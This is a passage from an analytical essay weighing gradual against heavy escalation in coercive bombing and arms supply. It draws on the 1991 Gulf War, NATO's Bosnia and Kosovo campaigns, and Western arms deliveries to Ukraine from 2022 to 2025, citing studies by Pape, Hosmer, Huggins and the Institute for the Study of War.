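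When Powell heard the plan on 11 August, he asked what would happen on day six. Warden was confident the Iraqis would withdraw. Powell replied that he did not want them simply to go home, and that he would rather "leave smoking tanks as kilometer fence posts all the way to Baghdad". General Charles Horner, who would command the air war, did not believe six days of bombing could make the Iraqis withdraw.

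Powell's question points to a weakness in the case for a heavy opening. Unlike a coercer that starts small, one that starts with everything cannot do more if the first step fails, so it needs another plan. In 1990 that plan was an invasion. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, combined bombing and invasion. His aircraft would carry out an enlarged version of Instant Thunder while also attacking the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait, and about half a million troops would then attack on the ground.

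The coalition took more than five months to assemble all this. Saddam used the time to send more divisions to Kuwait and dig them in, so even the sudden opening of the 1991 air campaign came after a long warning.

The bombing started on 16 January 1991, Washington time. On each of the first three days the coalition flew about 1,400 combat sorties, about 1,200 of them against air defences and the kinds of targets Warden had chosen. Within nine days Iraq had lost more than three-quarters of its electricity. The coalition lost 38 aircraft in the whole war, or one for every 1,800 combat sorties. The campaign was far more successful than Rolling Thunder.

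The campaign didn't do what Warden had promised. Pape found that all 43 of the senior Iraqi political and military leaders he checked survived the war. No coup took place, the army went on receiving orders, and Saddam offered no concessions for nearly four weeks. On 12 February he asked a Soviet envoy, Yevgeny Primakov, practical questions about withdrawal. American bombs then killed hundreds of civilians in the Al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad, and shortly afterwards, on the 15th, Saddam mentioned withdrawal publicly for the first time. Supporters of decapitation credit the bunker attack with changing his mind, but his questions to Primakov came before it. The deaths also led Washington to stop almost all bombing of Baghdad, so Saddam was personally safer when he made his largest concessions.

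### Coerced or defeated?

The other part of the air campaign did far more damage to Saddam's plans. He was counting on a long and bloody ground battle that the Americans would not have the stomach for. Pape later estimated that over six weeks the bombing killed more than 30,000 Iraqi soldiers, persuaded another 100,000 to desert and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment. It also kept Iraq's reserves from moving to wherever the coalition might break through. Iraq's position changed quickly in the last days before the ground attack:

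- 12 August 1990: Saddam will discuss Kuwait only if Israel and Syria first agree to leave the territory they occupy.
- 15 February 1991: Iraq mentions withdrawal, with a long list of conditions.
- 21 February: Iraq accepts a Soviet plan for "full and unconditional withdrawal", without those conditions but with an end to sanctions.
- 22 February: Iraq agrees to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of Kuwait in 21.
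- 23 February: Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz confirms the offer in public.

President Bush had demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait City in two days and the whole country in seven, which would have forced its army to abandon most of its heavy weapons. Saddam refused, and the ground offensive began on 24 February. When he announced on the 26th that he was withdrawing, Bush answered that the war would go on until Iraqi soldiers laid down their arms. The offensive lasted about a hundred hours, in which coalition troops cut through the weakened front and drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait.

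Pape concludes that the coalition had coerced Iraq over Kuwait before the ground war, but had failed to make it give up its army. He thinks the offer was sincere because Iraq kept improving it, and because cheating would have been pointless while the coalition could restart the war within days. The political scientist Richard Herrmann thought Saddam was not serious. Pape had little access to Iraqi records, so his case rests mainly on Iraq's public statements and Primakov's memoirs.

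Iraq seems to have made its offer under coercion and left Kuwait in defeat. The army waiting in Saudi Arabia also contributed to the offer. Primakov had told Saddam that a ground attack was coming and would crush his forces, and the bombing of those forces made the warning believable. Air power and the threat of invasion worked together, so the case provides little evidence of what aircraft could have done alone.

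By the time Saddam offered concessions, the United States also no longer wanted them. On 21 February Schwarzkopf told Powell that if Iraq had six weeks to leave, Saddam would take his weapons home and tell everyone he had defied the United States. The campaign no longer really met Schelling's condition that the target be able to end the harm by complying, because Bush had decided that destroying Iraq's army was worth a ground war, whatever Iraq said about Kuwait.

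### Studies of many campaigns

So much else was going on during these two famous successes that it makes sense to look for patterns across more cases. Pape collected 33 attempts at coercion with strategic air power, from Germany's raids on Britain in 1917 to Iraq's missiles in 1991. He left out disputes over minor stakes, such as the British bombing of tribesmen in Aden to collect a fine of five hundred dollars. He also left out cases where one side had a monopoly of force or where the target may not have understood the threat. He counted some campaigns as more than one case because circumstances changed during them, which brought the total to 40.

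He graded each case on two scales. Civilian vulnerability measures how much the population stood to suffer, and "high" means that at least 1 per cent might die. Military vulnerability measures how strongly the target's leaders expected to lose the disputed territory whatever they did. Coercion counted as a success if the target met the demands before its final defeat. The table shows successes out of total cases.

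| | Military vulnerability high or very high | Military vulnerability medium or low |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vulnerability high or very high | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Civilian vulnerability medium or low | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 |

Coercion therefore succeeded in 82 per cent of the cases where the target was losing militarily and in 9 per cent of the others. Civilian suffering made much less difference, and none once Pape removed four cases that involved nuclear weapons. His theory predicted 37 of the 40 outcomes. This very strong result may be slightly inflated, because Pape graded what leaders expected when he already knew how each case had ended.

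Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested the argument with a statistical model that estimates the effects of several factors on the chance of success at once. They covered all instances from 1917 to 1999. According to a *Reason* article, *Why Bombing Syria Isn't Likely to Work*, they found 53 cases, of which 19, or 36 per cent, succeeded. They counted a success if the target gave way to the threat alone or soon after the attack began, and a failure if the coercer backed down, gave up or had to destroy the target first. Like Pape, they found that military vulnerability made success more likely and civilian vulnerability had no effect. Whether the target was a democracy made no difference. Demanding that the target change its leaders made success less likely, which fits the fate of Instant Thunder.

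Neither result settles the argument about gradualism. Pape's test does not measure the speed of escalation. He treats gradual "risk" campaigns as a weaker kind of punishment and grades them on the same scale, so a city that bombers threaten gradually and one they burn in a night differ only in how much their people stand to suffer. He also counts North Vietnam in 1972 as a single success, which combines the failed Freedom Train campaign with the Linebacker campaigns that followed it. Horowitz and Reiter tested three hypotheses about vulnerability, type of government and demands for new leaders, none of them about the pace of escalation.

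Adding a measure of speed would be of limited help. Gurantz (2022), in *Does punishment work?*, argues that studies of famous bombing campaigns draw on cases where punishment was likely to fail, because they leave out targets that gave in to the threat alone. Pace would create a similar problem, because governments tend to go slowly when they fear a great power behind the target, as Johnson did, and to strike hard when the target stands alone, as Iraq did. Heavy campaigns could then succeed more often even if their speed contributed nothing.

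### The four questions

Freedom Train failed to impress Hanoi, but the North Vietnamese army was advancing at the time and would probably have kept going whatever Nixon bombed. Saddam did doubt American resolve, and he expected heavy ground casualties to break it. Weeks of bombing, in which the coalition lost very few men, did not obviously prove him wrong.

North Vietnam and Iraq both used the time they had before the heavy bombing. When Nixon stopped bombing the northern part of North Vietnam in October 1972, the North Vietnamese rebuilt supply depots and reopened the railways from China, so some of the December raids hit the same kinds of target again. The Iraqis reinforced Kuwait and hid most of their aircraft in hardened shelters, but neither measure helped them much once the bombing started.

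Heavy bombing from the first week would probably have served Nixon better than Freedom Train did, because it could have hit an army on the roads, although he would have had to start with fewer aircraft because most of the reinforcements were still on their way. In 1991 a fast, heavy attack worked against an army in the desert, but Warden's six-day version, which was the purest test of a sudden attack, did not work.

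Intervention by another great power, which restraint was meant to prevent, was less of a risk in 1972 and 1991 than in 1965. China and the Soviet Union stayed out after Nixon mined Haiphong in 1972, and no great power was ready to fight for Iraq in 1991. Israel's restraint probably mattered most in 1991. Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities to provoke a response that might have split the Arab states from the coalition, but Israel did not retaliate.

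## Bosnia and Kosovo, 1993–99: gradual bombing that ended in concessions

NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Serb forces twice in the 1990s. Both times it started with light strikes, escalated and won most of its demands. This record conflicted with the belief in overwhelming force that many American officers had brought home from the 1991 Gulf War, but it only partly supports gradual escalation. In Bosnia, small strikes failed for more than a year before a much heavier campaign succeeded in about two weeks. In Kosovo, NATO raised the pressure in stages until the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, gave in, but by then his forces had driven 863,000 people out of the province.

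### Deny Flight and the hostages

Bosnia left Yugoslavia in 1992, and the Bosnian Serbs, supplied by Milosevic's Serbia, went to war to carve out a state of their own. The United Nations sent peacekeepers and declared six threatened towns "safe areas". NATO aircraft began monitoring a ban on military flights in October 1992, and in April 1993, under Operation Deny Flight, NATO gained authority to shoot down violators. That summer the UN also authorised NATO to defend peacekeepers from the air and to plan retaliatory strikes.

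NATO seldom used these powers. Huggins counts only 63 aircraft that dropped weapons between April 1994 and July 1995. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deliberate Force*, 39 of these took part in a single raid on an airfield in Serb-held Croatia that the Serbs had used to attack the safe area of Bihac. In most of the other strikes, two aircraft attacked a vehicle, a missile radar or some troops.

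The main obstacle was the "dual key" rule, which required both NATO and the UN to approve each strike. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, wanted to keep the UN neutral and worried about his lightly armed peacekeepers. At first he insisted on approving every strike himself, and officers often could not reach him in time. Many peacekeepers who called for air support never received it.

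His fear for the peacekeepers was justified. After NATO bombed Serb positions near Gorazde in April 1994, the Bosnian Serbs took 150 peacekeepers hostage. In May 1995 NATO hit an ammunition depot near Pale, the Bosnian Serb capital, on two successive days. The Bosnian Serbs seized 370 peacekeepers and used them as human shields, and NATO stopped bombing. In July the Bosnian Serbs overran Srebrenica despite a single strike by two NATO aircraft, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Then they took the safe area of Zepa.

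The Bosnian Serbs had tested NATO's resolve by taking peacekeepers hostage, and NATO had backed down. They did not have to guess at its resolve from the size of its strikes. Heavier strikes could have been met with more hostage-taking as long as the peacekeepers remained within reach.

### Deliberate Force

At a conference in London on 21 July 1995, ten days after Srebrenica fell, sixteen governments agreed to large-scale air strikes if the Bosnian Serbs attacked Gorazde. NATO's governing body, the North Atlantic Council, soon extended the threat to the other remaining safe areas and settled most of the details in advance:

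- It listed events that would trigger the bombing, so that commanders could start without another political debate.
- It divided Bosnian Serb territory into two overlapping zones. A threat to one safe area would expose targets throughout its zone.
- It sorted targets into three groups. Option One covered forces that threatened a safe area directly, Option Two covered things that could help to threaten one, such as depots and bridges, and Option Three covered infrastructure in general. The Council approved the first two.
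- It allowed attacks on Bosnian Serb air defences anywhere in Bosnia once a trigger event had occurred.

Boutros-Ghali gave the UN's authority to approve air strikes to his military commander, General Bernard Janvier. The UN also quietly pulled its scattered troops back to positions they could defend, which made it much harder for the Bosnian Serbs to take hostages.

On 28 August a mortar bomb killed at least 37 people in a Sarajevo market, and the UN concluded that the Bosnian Serbs had fired it. Owen (1997), in *The Balkans Air Campaign Study*, describes the response, Operation Deliberate Force, almost hour by hour. The UN asked for a day to get its troops under cover, and the first jets crossed the coast early on 30 August. Two days later Janvier obtained a pause to negotiate with General Ratko Mladic, the Bosnian Serb commander. Mladic left his heavy weapons around Sarajevo during the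 four-day pause, so NATO resumed the bombing on 5 September. The bombing stopped on 14 September, when the Bosnian Serbs agreed to withdraw the weapons and end their attacks on the city.

NATO flew 3,515 sorties, released 1,026 bombs and missiles at 48 targets, and lost one aircraft. The bombing was far heavier than anything NATO had attempted during Deny Flight, but the coalition had flown about as many sorties against Iraq on one busy day in 1991.

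The pause could easily have been a mistake. Robert Hunter, the American ambassador to NATO, believed it revived the Bosnian Serbs' hope that the alliance would back off after a few half-hearted strikes. He expected some allies to oppose resuming the bombing, but all of them agreed to it, and they spent an hour and a half arguing over whether to give the Serbs 48 or 72 hours. Participants interviewed for the study called the resumption the campaign's pivotal moment. The pause was short, came with a specific demand, and ended in more bombing when the Serbs failed to comply, whereas pauses in Vietnam had given Hanoi time to move supplies.

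Deliberate Force still escalated in steps. Lieutenant General Michael Ryan, who ran the air campaign, first attacked positions around Sarajevo and air defences, then depots, bridges and communications. On 9 September he began concentrated attacks on air defences in the north-west, and the next day an American ship fired 13 Tomahawk cruise missiles at targets there. Ryan wanted the missiles because the defences were dangerous to pilots. But the Bosnian Serbs saw them as a major escalation, which unintentionally made them one of the campaign's most effective signals. Several NATO governments also saw them as a major escalation and complained that nobody had consulted them.

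Huggins treats Deny Flight and Deliberate Force as one graduated campaign, though he admits that nobody planned it that way. This reading is generous to gradualism, since a critic could equally say that small steps failed until NATO gave them up. Huggins himself attributes the success to using air power as a "blunt instrument". Deliberate Force on its own provides better evidence for gradualism. NATO spared most of the infrastructure in Option Three and increased the pressure in stages, but its commanders did not have to reopen the political argument before each stage.

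### The ground offensive in Bosnia

The bombing coincided with the Serbs' worst defeats of the war. In August the Croatian army used nearly 100,000 troops to retake the Krajina, the largest Serb-held part of Croatia. Croat and Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) forces then advanced through western Bosnia, and by mid-September the Serbs' share of Bosnia had fallen from 70 per cent to about 51 per cent. Norman Cigar, a regional specialist whom Owen cites, thinks these losses did more than the bombing to make the Serbs accept the UN's demands, because the bombing had little direct effect on their military strength.

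Most of the diplomats and commanders in Owen's account thought the bombing and the ground war reinforced each other. When NATO bombed communications sites in the north-west on 10 September, Bosnian Serb commanders could no longer coordinate their defence, and it began to crumble. Nobody has found evidence that NATO planned this with the Croats or Bosniaks. The diplomats and commanders had ordered the bombing or used it in negotiations, so they had reason to rate it highly. But two of them recalled that Serb negotiators relaxed when the bombing paused, and one recalled that the negotiators' resistance weakened rapidly after it resumed, changes that the ground war alone can't easily explain.

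The combination fits Pape's theory, in which air power works best alongside an advancing army. The terms also helped, because on 8 September the American negotiator, Richard Holbrooke, got the parties to agree that Bosnia would contain a Serb republic with 49 per cent of the land, close to what the Serbs still held by mid-month. The bombing had an even narrower official purpose, to protect the safe areas. As Radovan Karadzic, the Bosnian Serb leader, left the final talks, he asked Holbrooke, "We are ready for peace. Why did you bomb us?"

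### Kosovo and the three-day war

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a large Albanian majority, and some Albanians had taken up arms for independence as the Kosovo Liberation Army. In early 1999 Western governments drew up a settlement at Rambouillet, in France. It would have sharply reduced the Serbian forces in Kosovo and brought in a NATO-led force, and Serbs feared that it would lead to a referendum on independence. Milosevic, who had built his career on Serbian control of Kosovo, refused to sign. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001), a study for the US Air Force, argues that he might have lost power if he had signed without a fight.

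NATO started bombing on 24 March 1999. Many allied leaders expected Milosevic to give in within days, and talk of a two- or three-day campaign had reached Belgrade. Two Western sources told one journalist there that the first strikes would last three days, "to give Milosevic something to think about". Milosevic also had a recent precedent in Iraq, where American and British aircraft had stopped bombing after four days in December 1998 although Saddam Hussein had conceded nothing. A French officer at NATO headquarters later admitted giving Serbian agents details of targets, details he called harmless.

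Kosovo is better evidence for the signalling argument than anything from Vietnam. Milosevic probably expected a light, brief campaign and planned to outlast it. But he based that expectation largely on what officials were saying and on earlier American behaviour. The same light opening might have worried him more if the allies had privately prepared for a long war.

Milošević used the first days of the bombing to drive Albanians out of Kosovo. Serbian forces had stepped up the expulsions on 20 March, when international monitors left, and extended them across the province once the bombing began. By the morning of 2 April, 177,500 Kosovo Albanians had reached neighbouring countries, and 130,000 more arrived in Albania and Macedonia on 3 April. By June, Serbian forces had expelled 863,000, and perhaps another 590,000 were homeless inside Kosovo. Police and border guards confiscated refugees'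 identity papers, apparently to keep them from coming back.

Hosmer thinks Milosevic wanted to destroy the Kosovo Liberation Army, permanently reduce the Albanian majority and persuade NATO that its bombing was making matters worse. Milosevic miscalculated badly, because the expulsions hardened NATO's terms and made its governments more willing to continue the bombing, even after it had killed civilians.

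### Short, Clark and the widening target list

The campaign, Operation Allied Force, lasted 78 days. NATO had about 350 aircraft at the start and about 1,000 by the end, and its target list grew from 169 entries to more than 900. NATO first attacked air defences and soon added Serbian forces in Kosovo and southern Serbia. On 3 April missiles hit government ministries in central Belgrade. On 2 May American aircraft scattered carbon filaments over the power grid, cutting off electricity to much of Serbia for several hours. Later that month they attacked the grid with ordinary bombs. In all, NATO flew about 38,000 sorties and lost two aircraft to enemy fire.

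The American generals in charge disagreed about what to hit. Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave priority to the Serbian army and police in Kosovo because they were carrying out the expulsions. Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, thought searching for tanks from the air was a waste of effort and wanted to concentrate on Belgrade. In one video conference Short called a planned strike on a police headquarters in the capital the jewel in the crown, and Clark answered that his own jewel was B-52s over Kosovo. After the war Short said he would have cut Belgrade's power on the first night.

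Hosmer's evidence mostly supports Short on the choice of targets. The Serbian army dispersed before the bombing began and hid its equipment in woods, shelters and villages. Most of its armour and artillery survived, and it kept expelling people. Most of the pressure on Milosevic came from damage to bridges, factories, fuel and electricity in Serbia. But Clark had to hold together an alliance of 19 governments, and he could hardly have justified to them a campaign that ignored the forces responsible for the expulsions.

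Some of Short's supporters believed that heavy attacks on Belgrade from the start would have ended the war in about three to four weeks, a quarter to a third of the time it took. Hosmer accepts that this could have shortened the war, but doubts it would have done so by that much. Milosevic needed time to learn that the refugees would not break NATO's unity and that Russia would not save him. The Serbian public rallied to him at first, and it took about a month for people to grow tired enough of air raid warnings to accept concessions. Hosmer also worries that early devastation would have left Serbia's leaders with little more to lose, the danger of "killing the hostage" that had troubled American planners in 1965. RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, a summary of Benjamin Lambeth's book on the campaign, is more critical, calling the operation a "suboptimal use of air power" that was prolonged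 by strategic and operational failings.

### Why Milosevic conceded

On 2 June President Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, brought Milosevic NATO's terms. He accepted them the next day, agreeing to withdraw all his forces from Kosovo, let the refugees return, and admit a peacekeeping force under NATO's command.

According to Hosmer, Milosevic conceded mainly because he feared the bombing still to come. He and his colleagues believed that if they refused, NATO would destroy Serbia's remaining bridges, power stations, telephones and factories. Three-quarters of Serbian homes depended on electricity for heating, so a winter without it might have led to protests. In Pape's formula, p(C), the probability of suffering costs by continuing to resist, had risen sharply. Gradualism is supposed to work this way, though Pape thinks it rarely does.

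The threat worked partly because Serbia's leaders misunderstood it. They thought NATO was killing civilians deliberately and could bomb whatever it liked. NATO's commanders, meanwhile, were complaining about slow approvals and tightening rules. If Milosevic had understood how constrained they felt, he might have held out longer.

Russia's change of position also mattered. Milosevic had counted on Moscow to press for an end to the bombing, but President Boris Yeltsin cared more about relations with the West. Once Russia endorsed the terms, Milosevic had no one left to appeal to, and he expected a refusal to give NATO an excuse for even heavier attacks.

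Fear of an invasion is harder to assess. Hosmer considers it a lesser factor because NATO had not agreed to invade and deploying enough troops would have taken two to three months. But he says that Moscow seems to have believed an invasion was coming, and that this helped persuade Yeltsin to abandon Milosevic. The threat may therefore have influenced Milosevic more through Russia than directly.

The bombing could have these effects only if NATO kept going. Milosevic had expected civilian deaths, captured pilots and the flood of refugees to divide the allies, but the allies stayed together. NATO also made its terms slightly easier to accept. Unlike the Rambouillet text, the new terms did not allow NATO troops to move through Yugoslavia outside Kosovo, and they did not mention a referendum.

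Hosmer concedes that any account of Milosevic's motives is somewhat speculative, because there are no authoritative records or detailed interviews. But Milosevic and his associates said he gave in because he feared further bombing, and the timing makes Russia's part hard to dismiss. The two explanations are compatible, since losing Russian support made the threat of more bombing much more believable.

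### Huggins's conditions

In the year after Kosovo, Huggins wrote his thesis on when gradual air campaigns succeed. He started from Schelling, who told him by email that he had never defined gradualism in his writings. Huggins inferred from Schelling's remarks on compellence that leaders must control a gradual campaign from the top, know the target very well and communicate with it clearly.

He then compared three campaigns: Rolling Thunder, Bosnia, and the Israeli air raids on Egypt during the War of Attrition in 1969–70. The Israelis started with targets near the Suez Canal, and the small steps misled them, because they took the lack of a Soviet reaction to each one as a sign that they could safely go further. In January 1970 they began bombing deep inside Egypt. President Nasser flew to Moscow within weeks, and the Soviet Union sent missile crews and pilots to defend him. Israel had to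 abandon the deep raids in April.

Huggins concluded that the success of a gradual campaign depends mainly on its circumstances, and he set out several conditions for it. He thought it was too early to judge Kosovo, so that campaign is a useful test of his conditions. Bosnia is a weaker test because he drew most of his favourable lessons from it.

| Condition | Bosnia, August–September 1995 | Kosovo, March–June 1999 |
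|---|---|---|
| Isolate the target from its backers | Met: Milosevic had broken with the Bosnian Serbs in 1994 | Met only in June, when Russia endorsed NATO's terms |
| Know what the target values and how it will react | Largely met | Not met: NATO expected a short war |
| Avoid relying on bombing to send subtle messages | Met: Holbrooke did the talking | Not met at first |
| Control the air | Met | Largely met, though surviving missiles kept most aircraft high |
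| Coordinate bombing with diplomacy | Not met: Holbrooke and Ryan never spoke | Largely met by June |
| Set political limits, then let commanders run the campaign | Met | Not met: governments went on vetting sensitive targets |

The evidence best supports the importance of isolating the target. Milosevic conceded the day after Russia joined in presenting NATO's terms, whereas North Vietnam and Egypt each had a great power to sustain them. The evidence is weaker for Huggins's claim that knowledge of the target is necessary. NATO badly misjudged Milosevic and still succeeded, probably because it was strong enough to survive the mistake. Detailed political control also seems less harmful than Huggins thought. It slowed the Kosovo campaign, but it may have kept some governments in the war.

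### The coalition argument

Kosovo suggests that a heavy opening may be a bad idea even if it would not provoke the target, because the coercer's allies might refuse to take part. Stockton (2001) observes in *Seeking Middle Ground* that governments act in coalitions because they need international legitimacy, and that political constraints on force tend to produce a "lowest common denominator" strategy, often gradual escalation. NATO needed the consent of every member. Hosmer concludes that heavy attacks on Belgrade at the outset were "never a feasible option", because the allies had turned to bombing reluctantly and hoped a little would be enough.

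The argument works in an invented example where 100 alliances face the same target. In 40, the members would accept either a heavy opening or small steps, in 50 only small steps, and in 10 neither. A heavy opening succeeds 80 per cent of the time and small steps 50 per cent. If every alliance insists on a heavy opening, 40 can act and 32 succeed. If every alliance chooses small steps, 90 can act and 45 succeed, despite the lower success rate.

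But an alliance could propose the heavy opening first and fall back on small steps if some members refused. Then 32 alliances would succeed with the heavy opening and 25 with small steps, for a total of 57. The coalition argument is therefore strongest when arguing over the heavy option would leave the allies too divided to act or show the target that they were divided. This was a danger in 1999, because Milosevic's plan was to split them.

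Small steps can also change what allies will accept later. Governments that would not have approved attacks on Serbia's electricity supply in March approved them in May, once milder measures had failed and the alliance's reputation was at stake. Hunter saw something similar in Bosnia, when governments that had hesitated for years to begin a serious campaign quickly agreed to resume it.

### Who pays for the delay

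The reply is that other people suffer while the allies reach this agreement. Between March and June 1999, Serbian forces killed about 10,000 Kosovo Albanians. The governments in Brussels took weeks to agree on heavier attacks, and the people they were trying to protect had no say in the pace. Pape's formula includes only what the target stands to gain and lose, so it leaves out the harm to these people.

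The objection is strongest for Bosnia. The allies agreed to a serious campaign within days of the fall of Srebrenica, so they did not need a series of small strikes to persuade them. They could also have taken the main practical step, moving the peacekeepers out of reach, earlier. That would have exposed the safe areas for a time, but the peacekeepers were not protecting Srebrenica well anyway.

In Kosovo a heavier opening would probably have saved fewer people than its supporters suggest. More than a third of the refugees who left the province had reached neighbouring countries by 3 April, the eleventh day of the bombing. Even if Short's campaign had succeeded in three to four weeks, the optimistic estimate, it would have come too late for them, and aircraft had little success against the small groups of police and soldiers who were driving people out of the villages. It might have saved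 people who died in May while killing more Serbian civilians in March. A ground force on the border, ready before the bombing began, would have been a more serious threat to the men doing the killing, but the allies were even less willing to provide one.

### The four questions

In both Bosnia and Kosovo, gradual escalation made NATO look weak. The Bosnian Serbs concluded that they could stop NATO by taking hostages, and Milosevic expected a bombing campaign he could outlast. Both were eventually proved wrong, but thousands of people had died by then.

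Both targets adapted to the bombing. The Bosnian Serbs took UN troops hostage, which worked until the UN moved its troops out of reach. In Kosovo, Milosevic protected his army very effectively, but his attempt to use refugees as leverage backfired.

Heavier bombing in Bosnia would probably have worked better in the spring of 1995 if the UN had first secured its peacekeepers, even though the Serbs were not yet losing on the ground. In Kosovo, heavier bombing might have shortened the war by some weeks, but NATO's members would not have agreed to it.

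Restraint probably did little to prevent a wider war, because Russia was weak and had no wish to fight for the Bosnian Serbs or Serbia. The most dangerous moment with Russia came after the bombing, when Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, ahead of NATO. Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted to block the runway, but the British general commanding the NATO force in Kosovo refused.

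## Arming Ukraine by instalments, 2022–25

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies sent Ukraine heavier weapons one type at a time, usually after a long argument about each. They were putting pressure on Russia through an army they did not command, whose government had its own aims, whereas NATO had bombed Serbia with its own aircraft and could stop when it liked. Russia, unlike Serbia or North Vietnam, could also respond with nuclear weapons.

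Russia was also trying to coerce the West. According to Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Moscow invoked its nuclear arsenal to keep NATO out of the war and to limit the quantity, quality and use of the arms Ukraine received. Each new weapon therefore tested a Russian threat as well as raising the pressure on Russia's army.

The policy is hard to judge, partly because its aim was modest and never quite clear. *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine* (Allison, 2025) suggests that President Biden wanted to avoid a direct war with Russia and to give it no excuse to use a nuclear weapon. Arguably he also wanted to keep Ukraine from clearly losing, a more modest aim than helping it to win.

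### From howitzers to strikes inside Russia

In May 2022 Biden promised not to send American troops or attack Russian forces unless Russia attacked the United States or its allies. He also refused to send rockets that could reach Russia. He kept the promise about troops but slowly gave up the limit on rockets.

The dates below come from *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 29, 2023* (Kagan, Kagan and colleagues, 2023), *Former spy boss* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) and Allison. *Former spy boss* is an article about an interview that Illia Pavlenko, a former Ukrainian intelligence chief, gave to the news outlet RBC-Ukraine.

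| Weapon or permission | Request or decision | Arrival or first use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy howitzers | US approval on 21 April 2022 | 29 April 2022 | 8 days from approval |
| HIMARS rocket launchers | US approval in late May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | About 4 weeks from approval |
| Patriot air defence missiles | US announcement in December 2022 | April 2023 | About 4 months from announcement |
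| Leopard 2 tanks | Need clear by June 2022, approval on 25 January 2023 | After crews had trained | About 7 months before approval |
| Storm Shadow cruise missiles | British decision | May 2023 | Over a year into the war |
| ATACMS ballistic missiles | Repeated requests in 2022 and 2023 | October 2023, with a longer-range version in early 2024 | Probably over a year from request |
| F-16 fighters | Requests from early 2022, US agreement in June 2023 | 2024 | About 2 years from request |
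| Strikes inside Russia with US weapons | Permission near the border in spring 2024, deeper in the autumn | Deeper strikes in November 2024 | About 5 months between the two permissions |

Only the delays before approval count as gradualism. HIMARS reached Ukraine within weeks of approval, but F-16s took more than a year to approve and then months more to arrive, because Ukraine needed trained pilots, spare parts and repair depots. Governments that expect to send a weapon eventually can still shorten the later delay by starting the training early.

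### The case against instalments

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, has made the fullest case against this approach. Kagan and colleagues, writing for the institute, argue that it was clear by June 2022 that Ukraine would need Western tanks, because its army depended on Soviet-made weapons, friendly countries were running out of Soviet ammunition, and the West could not produce more in quantity. They say that if governments had begun preparing then, Ukrainian crews could have been using the tanks by November or December.

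Ukraine had the initiative that autumn. In September its army recovered about 12,000 square kilometres near Kharkiv in six days, and by 11 November it had retaken the part of Kherson province west of the Dnipro river. Then its advance stopped. Kagan and colleagues think its commanders became more cautious because nobody had promised to replace the equipment they would lose in another offensive. Meanwhile, Russia brought in mobilised reservists and convicts and built fortifications.

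*Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers, reports that by the spring of 2023 the Russian defences were more than 30 kilometres deep in places. They included anti-tank ditches six metres wide, concrete firing posts and unmarked minefields. When Ukraine attacked in the south that summer, it faced about 105,000 soldiers and 470 tanks on the main axis, and the offensive failed.

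The Institute for the Study of War's *Seizing the Initiative against Russia* (2025) argues that the slow pace also gave Russia time to expand its arms industry and to get shells from North Korea, drone technology from Iran and help with production from China. It says the pace let President Putin deal with one crisis at a time. The institute wants Western pressure to change "from a stream to a waterfall", with many measures at once and no pauses. Russian military spending rose by 41.9 per cent in real terms between 2023 and 2024, according to figures in Hamel's *Russia's Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine* (2026).

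But Russia would have done some of this anyway. It called up reservists because it was losing, and a stronger Ukrainian offensive might have made it do so sooner. Kagan and colleagues themselves mention autumn mud, the time it takes to learn new weapons and Ukraine's own decisions. Euromaidan Press adds that the Kharkiv offensive succeeded because few Russian soldiers were there, and that Ukrainian commanders were too optimistic in 2023.

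Some delays also had nothing to do with managing escalation or signalling to Moscow. One came in early 2024, when the US Congress held up military funding. In *How Delays in Western Aid Gave Russia the Initiative*, Bailey and Kagan (2024) blame the long American debate for helping Russia to advance.

### How Russia adjusted to HIMARS

HIMARS is a truck-mounted launcher whose standard rockets reach about 80 kilometres. Russian forces were unusually vulnerable to it when it arrived because they depended on railways, kept ammunition in large dumps and seldom moved their command posts, according to analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute.

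Ukrainian crews began firing HIMARS on 25 June 2022. The BBC's Russian service counted 14 ammunition dumps destroyed by 8 July, according to Hromadske's *HIMARS strikes on Russian ammo dumps likely impairing invaders’ ability to conduct artillery fire*. By 14 July, three weeks after the launchers arrived, Ukraine's General Staff was reporting that the Russians had decided to move their depots.

Watling and Reynolds report that in July the strikes pushed Russian headquarters back more than 120 kilometres from the front, which caused the Russians serious trouble in the autumn. By winter, they write, the Russians had largely solved the problem. They dispersed the headquarters and connected them to forward command posts by cable, often through the Ukrainian telephone network in occupied territory. Gunners stopped piling shells beside their guns and moved between firing positions stocked with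 enough ammunition for one salvo. Air defence crews linked their short-range missiles to long-range radars and began to shoot down a significant number of the rockets. Jamming also helped. By April 2024 the Ukrainians sometimes needed two or three rockets to destroy a target that had once taken one, according to StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2024).

These changes meant that Russian supplies had to travel further by truck. They also contributed to a fall in Russian artillery fire, from between 20,000 and 60,000 rounds a day in 2022 to between 12,000 and 38,000 in early 2023, although part of the fall came from a shortage of shells.

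The Russians would have adapted to HIMARS however fast other weapons followed. The instalments mattered because Russian supply and command were in disorder for perhaps six months, and Ukraine had no Western tanks to exploit the disorder. Its rockets also could not reach the Russian headquarters once they had moved. Britain's Storm Shadow missiles could, but they came in May 2023, after the Russians had reorganised. This is strong evidence for the adaptation argument, though the problem was the gaps between weapons more than the lateness of any one of them.

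### Crossing red lines a little at a time

Defenders of the slow approach worry about escalation to nuclear war. They also argue that small steps let the West cross Russian "red lines" safely. Putin deliberately kept these lines vague, and said in 2021 that Russia would decide in each case where they lay. The West in effect used salami tactics to cross them. American officials told the *Washington Post* that if Russia did not respond to one step, they would ask, "can we do the next thing?" Sergei Markov, a Russian analyst, complained that the Americans were cutting Russia's big red lines into dozens of thin threads, so that crossing any one would not be a big event.

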